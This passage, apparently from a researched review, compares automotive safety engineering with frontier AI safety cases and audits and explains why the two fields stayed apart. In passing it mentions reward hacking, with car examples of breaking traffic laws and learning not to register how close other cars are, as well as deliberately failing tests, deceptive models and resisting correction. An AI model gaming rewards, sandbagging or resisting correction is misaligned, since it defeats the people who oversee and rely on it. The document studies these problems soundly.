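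Consent is another obstacle to applying the idea to frontier AI. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could affect people in countries that had no say in its release. Road users also bear risks that a manufacturer accepted, but governments regulate cars and can order recalls. Feakins and colleagues write that regulators and users should help decide how much risk to tolerate, but propose no procedure for doing so.

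### Independent assessment and frontier AI auditing

ISO 26262 requires reviewers to be more independent when a system is more dangerous, but no frontier AI standard has this requirement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. A developer that grants deeper access can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

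In the proposed audits, independent experts would use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, including models used only internally, because a sound test of one model can misrepresent the organisation's total risk.

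Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels. These measure how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies more on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
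| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The best practice of early 2026 was therefore the lowest of the four levels. The proposal would audit the companies with the most advanced models more strictly. In some respects it goes further than ISO 26262, which allows an assessor to work for the manufacturer. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors who disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs.

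An audit of a frontier model can also become misleading within days, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They propose occasional deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes, and automatic monitoring in between.

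Automotive assessment is difficult to copy because an assessor needs criteria to assess against. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves many judgements open, but it lists the work a company must do. Frontier auditors would have to rely on regulations, emerging good practice and the company's own policies, which Greenblatt considers extremely weak and vague. A company could pass an audit by keeping overly modest promises, so the proposal would work best alongside the shared standards that the York researchers recommend.

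## Why did the two communities stay largely separate?

Automotive safety engineers and AI safety researchers were in touch years before anyone proposed safety cases for frontier models. Engineers cited AI safety research in 2017, and from 2019 people from both fields helped run the same workshops. The safety cases that frontier researchers have drafted since 2024 show little sign of this contact. Researchers who study the AI safety community have mostly compared it with AI ethics, so any explanation of why it stayed largely separate from automotive safety engineering relies partly on inference.

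### What car engineers took from *Concrete Problems*

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". This is close to what ISO 26262 calls a malfunction, and it leaves out deliberate misuse. They listed five research problems:

- side effects that the designers did not want;
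- reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in an unintended way;
- goals that are too expensive for people to check often;
- harm that a system does while it explores and learns;
- distributional shift.

Two groups of car engineers cited the paper in 2017. In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann made distributional shift a sub-goal of their safety case. They explained that in traffic it would mean people driving differently once there are automated cars around them, and the appearance of pedestrians and vehicles changing over the years.

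Salay and colleagues discussed side effects and reward hacking, and thought ISO 26262 already covered both. Their example of a side effect is a car that breaks traffic laws to arrive sooner, and their example of reward hacking is a car that learns not to register how close it is to other cars.

The engineers used three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. The other two probably mattered less to them because a pedestrian detector learns from labelled images before the car goes on sale, so it does not explore on the road and developers can check its answers against the labels. The influence was small, since *Concrete Problems* is one of 31 references in each paper. But car engineers were borrowing from AI safety seven years before frontier researchers borrowed argument templates from work on autonomous vehicles.

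### Shared workshops

In 2019 two workshop series at general AI conferences began to bring the fields together: SafeAI, at AAAI, and AISafety, at IJCAI. EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019*, the first call for papers, invited work on scalable oversight (supervising systems that people cannot check often) as well as on standards, certification and automotive systems. The programme listed in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019) was similarly mixed. Peter Eckersley gave an invited talk on why an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities, should not have a utility function, a single score for how good an outcome is, and the first session of papers was about planning for autonomous systems. CSER's *AISafety workshop at IJCAI 2019* records that a Cambridge research centre on existential risk sponsored the AISafety workshop that year.

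The organisers of the third SafeAI workshop, held online in February 2021, included John McDermid of the University of York, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the defence company Lockheed Martin. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) lists more than 50 reviewers. They included Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for AI alignment at Berkeley, and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, along with Philip Koopman, Rick Salay and engineers from DENSO, Renault and NVIDIA.

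A list of reviewers is weak evidence that the two communities talked to each other, because each paper needed only two reviewers, who could work without meeting. The format did more to bring people together, since each session ended in a debate among its presenters. But the organisers grouped the 13 full papers by topic. A paper on test coverage for neural networks was in the session on assurance, while papers on side effects and on agents that can modify themselves were in the session on autonomous agents. As a result, engineers and alignment researchers could attend the same workshop and debate mostly with people in their own field.

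Alignment researchers kept contributing for some time. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2023* (2023) lists a paper that Russell co-wrote on learning rewards from several teachers. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports 11 submissions, compared with 44 for SafeAI in 2021. These are sister series at different conferences, so the difference does not prove a decline. The reviewers in 2024 included people from BMW, Audi, Renault, DENSO and York, but not Russell, Krakovna, Koopman or Salay. Clymer and colleagues had proposed safety cases for advanced AI five months before the workshop, but none of its eight accepted papers had a title about safety cases.

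### An attempt at a common map

The workshop organisers also tried to produce a single overview of AI safety. In *AI Safety Landscape*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) wanted researchers and engineers to agree on terms, known solutions and gaps. They named three related efforts: a research landscape from the Future of Life Institute, a body of knowledge from York, and a scheme from DeepMind that divides the field into specification, robustness and assurance.

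At their second meeting, in New York in February 2020, participants discussed whether AGI belonged on the map. One argument for including it was that some of its problems, such as value alignment, also arose in existing systems. The argument against was that AGI was hypothetical and some of its problems would appear only in much more powerful systems, so they might matter less to safety engineers and regulators in the near term. This objection was reasonable in 2020 but weakened within a few years as general-purpose models improved.

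The participants planned an interactive knowledge base and a specification for it within a couple of months. People at more than a dozen organisations offered to help. In October 2021 a directory of standards groups listed the *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), whose stated purpose was an interactive, consensus-based knowledge base. It was probably the successor to the workshops' project, although the listing does not mention the workshops. The map did not give the two fields a shared vocabulary for safety cases; frontier researchers took their definition from the British Ministry of Defence.

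### People who worked on both sides

York has the clearest connections to both fields. Ibrahim Habli and Richard Hawkins of York worked with Bosch engineers on the evidence for a pedestrian detector (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019). Seven years later, Habli co-wrote the York critique of frontier safety cases. Robin Bloomfield had studied autonomous vehicles before he advised on the cyber template and co-wrote work on confidence in frontier safety cases.

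Two workshop organisers also moved into frontier AI governance. José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, as did Ryan Tovcimak of UL Solutions, a company that certifies products. Mallah co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Experts could cross between the fields, but few did, and their work on frontier safety cases and audits dates from 2024 or later.

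### What studies of the field have measured

On one reading of the literature, there is hardly any gap between the two communities. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. Most of this work would be familiar to a car engineer. The papers dealt most often with noise and outliers in data, and least often with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that resists correction.

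The review's result depends heavily on how it selected papers. It searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in much ordinary work on reliable machine learning. It left out online forums, although it calls them central to some communities. The search ended in November 2023, before frontier researchers began to publish detailed safety cases. The review also left out papers that were too specific to one application, which could exclude an analysis of ISO 26262. It therefore shows that the fields study similar problems, but not that their members read each other's work.

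Co-authorship is a more direct measure of contact. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses it to study the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, in a network of 4,564 authors. The same method would suit car engineers and frontier researchers if it included people who contributed to only one paper. The study drops them, which removes 78% of the authors, but some of the people who connect two fields may have done so only once.

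*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) names safety engineering among the roots of AI safety. It also repeats Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's four kinds of relationship between AI ethics and AI safety researchers: confrontation, disengagement, "compartmentalized coexistence" and critical bridging. Nobody has applied the four to car engineers, but "compartmentalized coexistence" seems to best describe their relationship with AI safety researchers before 2024. The two groups did not quarrel, and for a time they shared a workshop.

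### Seven explanations

Several differences between the fields could explain this. Each would leave a different pattern in the evidence.

| Difference | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Hazards: errors, or deception and misuse | The groups share work on accidents and part over deliberate harm |
| Systems: a component, or a general-purpose model | They separate when general-purpose models arrive, and draw closer as cars adopt them |
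| Publishing: paid standards and committees, or preprints and forums | Ideas reach car engineers more easily than they reach AI researchers |
| Obligations: liability and approval, or voluntary promises | AI developers take up safety cases when others begin to demand evidence |
| Funders, careers and places | A few individuals carry most of the contact, and AI safety is distant from its other neighbours too |
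| Pace | Frontier researchers use older work that was ready in time and miss what came late |
| Ideas of proof | The groups disagree even after they read each other |

### Hazards

Car engineers adopted AI safety's ideas about accidental problems but had no use for the idea of a model that deliberately fails a test. Frontier researchers have to deal with attackers and possibly with deceptive models, and a standard for pedestrian detectors doesn't help with either. The prediction about hazards fits this part of the record.

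The difference in hazards poorly explains the separation in the early years. *Concrete Problems* was about accidents, so the two subjects overlapped strongly in 2016, yet the communities' contact amounted to a few citations. The difference also cannot explain why frontier researchers later borrowed from nuclear power, aviation and defence but passed over cars, since an engine failure is no more like deception than a missed pedestrian is.

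*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) used car crashes to show what AI safety researchers were missing. The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 was looking at a phone. An AI safety researcher might call this "absent supervision". But Uber's managers could supervise operators by reviewing their behaviour in the car. They rarely did, and US crash investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

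The other crash happened in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck whose white side the system could not distinguish from the sky. AI safety researchers study "safe interruptibility", the ability of a person to stop a system. This driver could have taken over at any time but did not, because of too much reliance on the automation. In both crashes, people did not use a safeguard that existed.

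Raji and Dobbe concluded that AI safety researchers often neglect engineering practice, from specification to maintenance. Two crashes cannot show how common this neglect was, and the works Raji and Dobbe cite date from 2020 or earlier. But the lesson also applies to frontier models. Engineers and AI researchers shared more hazards than their different vocabularies suggest. When Mylius applied hazard analysis to a company's AI agent, for example, one cause it identified was that staff under pressure might delay a shutdown.

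### A component or a general-purpose model

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann wrote in 2017 that engineers can set more specific performance criteria for a network with a narrower task. They expected the first networks in production cars to perform well-specified detection tasks, with other parts of the vehicle checking the results. Frontier developers, by contrast, sell models for uses that nobody has listed, which is a good reason not to copy a detailed method such as AMLAS, whose first stage assumes that engineers already know what the component must do.

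This can't have been the original cause, because the groups were already separate when much AI safety research concerned small learning agents, which were as bounded as a pedestrian detector and in some ways simpler. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found a cluster of papers on such agents, most of them tested in simulated environments, and compared the mathematics to control engineering.

The second half of the prediction looks more accurate so far. Cars now use models that accept spoken or written instructions, and Yu and colleagues had to argue that such a car would refuse dangerous instructions. Chatbot developers face the same task. It is too early to know whether the two communities will work on it together.

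### Prices, committees and forums

*Concrete Problems* was free to read in 2016, while Springer sells the 2017 safety case as a chapter for $29.95 and ISO charges for its standards. Ideas moved more easily from AI safety to automotive engineering than the other way, as we would expect if these prices helped keep the two communities apart.

Price cannot be the main reason, though. York offers both AMLAS and a manuscript of the 2019 paper on confidence arguments for free, but none of the founding frontier papers mentions either. Buhl and colleagues did cite UL 4600, so researchers who knew about a source seem to have been able to get it.

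Access to committees probably matters more than the price of documents, because much of what committee members learn is never published. Burton worked on an SAE report about machine learning in automated driving with people from Bosch, DENSO, General Motors, BMW, Continental, Aptiv, Qualcomm, NVIDIA and the self-driving company Wayve. No frontier developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI was represented. Outsiders could not take part in the discussions behind the report, though they could buy it once it was finished.

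Many AI safety researchers first publish on LessWrong, a public forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, new members of the Alignment Forum must first earn the trust of existing ones, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Anyone can read the posts, but LessWrong also covers subjects such as transhumanism, and the AI professor David Krueger has written there that some of its claims put off established academics. A safety engineer who needs sources that an assessor will accept presumably has even less reason to look there.

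### Obligations and liability

Automotive engineers wrote about ISO 26262 because their employers had to apply it or risk liability. AI developers had no comparable standard, so their researchers could choose their own questions.

The dates only partly support this explanation. Several proposals for safety cases appeared in the autumn after the Seoul commitments of May 2024, but Clymer and colleagues had published theirs two months before Seoul. The contrast between the industries is also less sharp than it looks, since ISO 26262 is not itself law.

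Liability may also have kept the best examples from being published. The companies that worked on SMIRK were reluctant to be named, even though it runs only in a simulator. Car makers do not normally publish the safety cases for cars they sell. Frontier researchers looking for a worked example from the industry would have found very few. Waymo's account of its approach, which two of the founding papers cite, was a rare exception.

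Frontier assessments have a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues note that when AI developers give outsiders deeper access, it is usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. To create stronger incentives, the researchers want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, and to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude. These measures would put AI developers under some of the pressure that led car makers to employ safety assessors.

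### Funders, careers and places

The two communities get their money from different sources. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that this grant-maker with close ties to the effective altruism movement has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. KI Absicherung received almost half of its budget from the German government. A donor who fears human extinction is likely to fund different research from a government that supports its car industry.

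*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how AI safety became a community with shared values and methods. Its members meet through web forums and career advice, make forecasts, write research papers and compete for prizes. A typical student in this account joins a university group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and follows safety research on the forums. The student would not come across a hazard analysis for brakes along the way. This path is also becoming more popular. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

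AI safety is also distant from other neighbouring fields, as we would expect if social ties were the cause. Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy. Academics who study language have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, reinvent existing methods. Both groups work on the same kind of model, and neither has to buy ISO standards or answer to an assessor, so differences in hazards, prices or liability cannot explain the distance between them.

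Krueger says that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Automotive safety engineers may have shared this view, but no comparable statement from the car industry confirms it.

Geography adds little to the explanation. The AI safety community is concentrated around San Francisco and London, while much of the automotive work came from Germany, Sweden, Canada and the north of England. But even where the two communities were close to each other, they had little contact until someone had a reason to seek it. AISI and York are in the same country, and robotaxis have been driving through San Francisco for years.

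Social ties explain more of the record than the other differences. They are consistent with how few people crossed over, and they help explain why frontier researchers cited Koopman and Bloomfield but not Burton. Bloomfield had direct contact with the people who wrote the cyber template. Koopman had written a book for a wide readership, while Burton published mainly for other safety engineers. This is an inference from a small sample, and a study of co-authors and acknowledgements could overturn it.

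### Pace

Frontier researchers often say that they cannot wait for traditional publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and compared that delay in frontier AI to three years in any other field. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that somebody who expects AGI within two years might see writing papers as standing around. Someone with that view is unlikely to join a standards committee like ISO's, which took three years to produce ISO/PAS 8800.

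This explains why frontier researchers did not wait for ISO/PAS 8800, but not why they missed work that was already finished. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann published their safety case in 2017, Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600 in 2020, and AMLAS followed in 2021. Frontier researchers were in a hurry, but they still found time to read older material, including a defence standard from 2007 and a paper from 2014 on the building blocks of assurance cases.

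### Ideas of proof

Feakins and colleagues at York provide the most direct evidence that the two communities, which they call "alignment" and "assurance", understand safety arguments differently. They quote Bowen and colleagues, who took a 1997 British defence standard to mean that evaluators "only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues reply that in safety engineering, evaluation continues until the system goes out of service. They suggest that Bowen's group may have formed its idea of a safety case from frontier AI papers.

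Other evidence suggests that frontier researchers now learn about safety cases from one another. The *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus*, two documents in which AI experts set out the state and priorities of the field, both cite Clymer and Buhl to define safety cases. A newcomer who starts with these documents could learn the method without reading anything by a safety engineer.

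Raji and Dobbe object to relying on theoretical or speculative models of failure, which they think have limited value until researchers have checked them against real cases. No such cases exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, so frontier researchers have to reason from experiments and forecasts. Car engineers have crash records, but they also face dangerous situations that nobody can safely stage.

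On some points, the groups agree more than they may realise. Burton wrote in a blog post for York, *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, that "a perfect assurance argument will never be possible during design time" and that engineers must therefore keep monitoring a system in use. Goemans and colleagues reached a similar position on cyberattacks. Safety engineers also disagree among themselves about whether a neural network can have a failure rate in the usual sense, as do frontier researchers about whether to write safety cases at all. Because people have to read an argument before they can reject it, different ideas of proof explain the friction since 2024 better than the silence before it.

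### Has the distance narrowed since 2024?

Frontier researchers and safety case specialists are closer than they were, and now write papers together. Frontier researchers have also tried a hazard analysis method from safety engineering on an AI agent. In 2026, Feakins and colleagues presented their critique at a conference on safe and ethical AI and asked for "stronger collaboration" between the fields. Feakins belongs to a centre at York that trains doctoral students in safe AI systems, so some future researchers may know both literatures from the start. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the *International AI Safety Report* from the viewpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that studies whole organisations as well as machines.

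The car industry has taken little part in this. Neither the York critique nor the auditing proposal lists a car maker or automotive supplier among its affiliations. In 2026 researchers announced the *1st IJCAI Workshop on Safe Physical AI*, for AI systems that act in the physical world, such as robots, self-driving cars and medical devices. A separate workshop will suit engineers who want detailed discussion of formal verification or safe control, but it also gives them one less reason to attend meetings where people might discuss language models.
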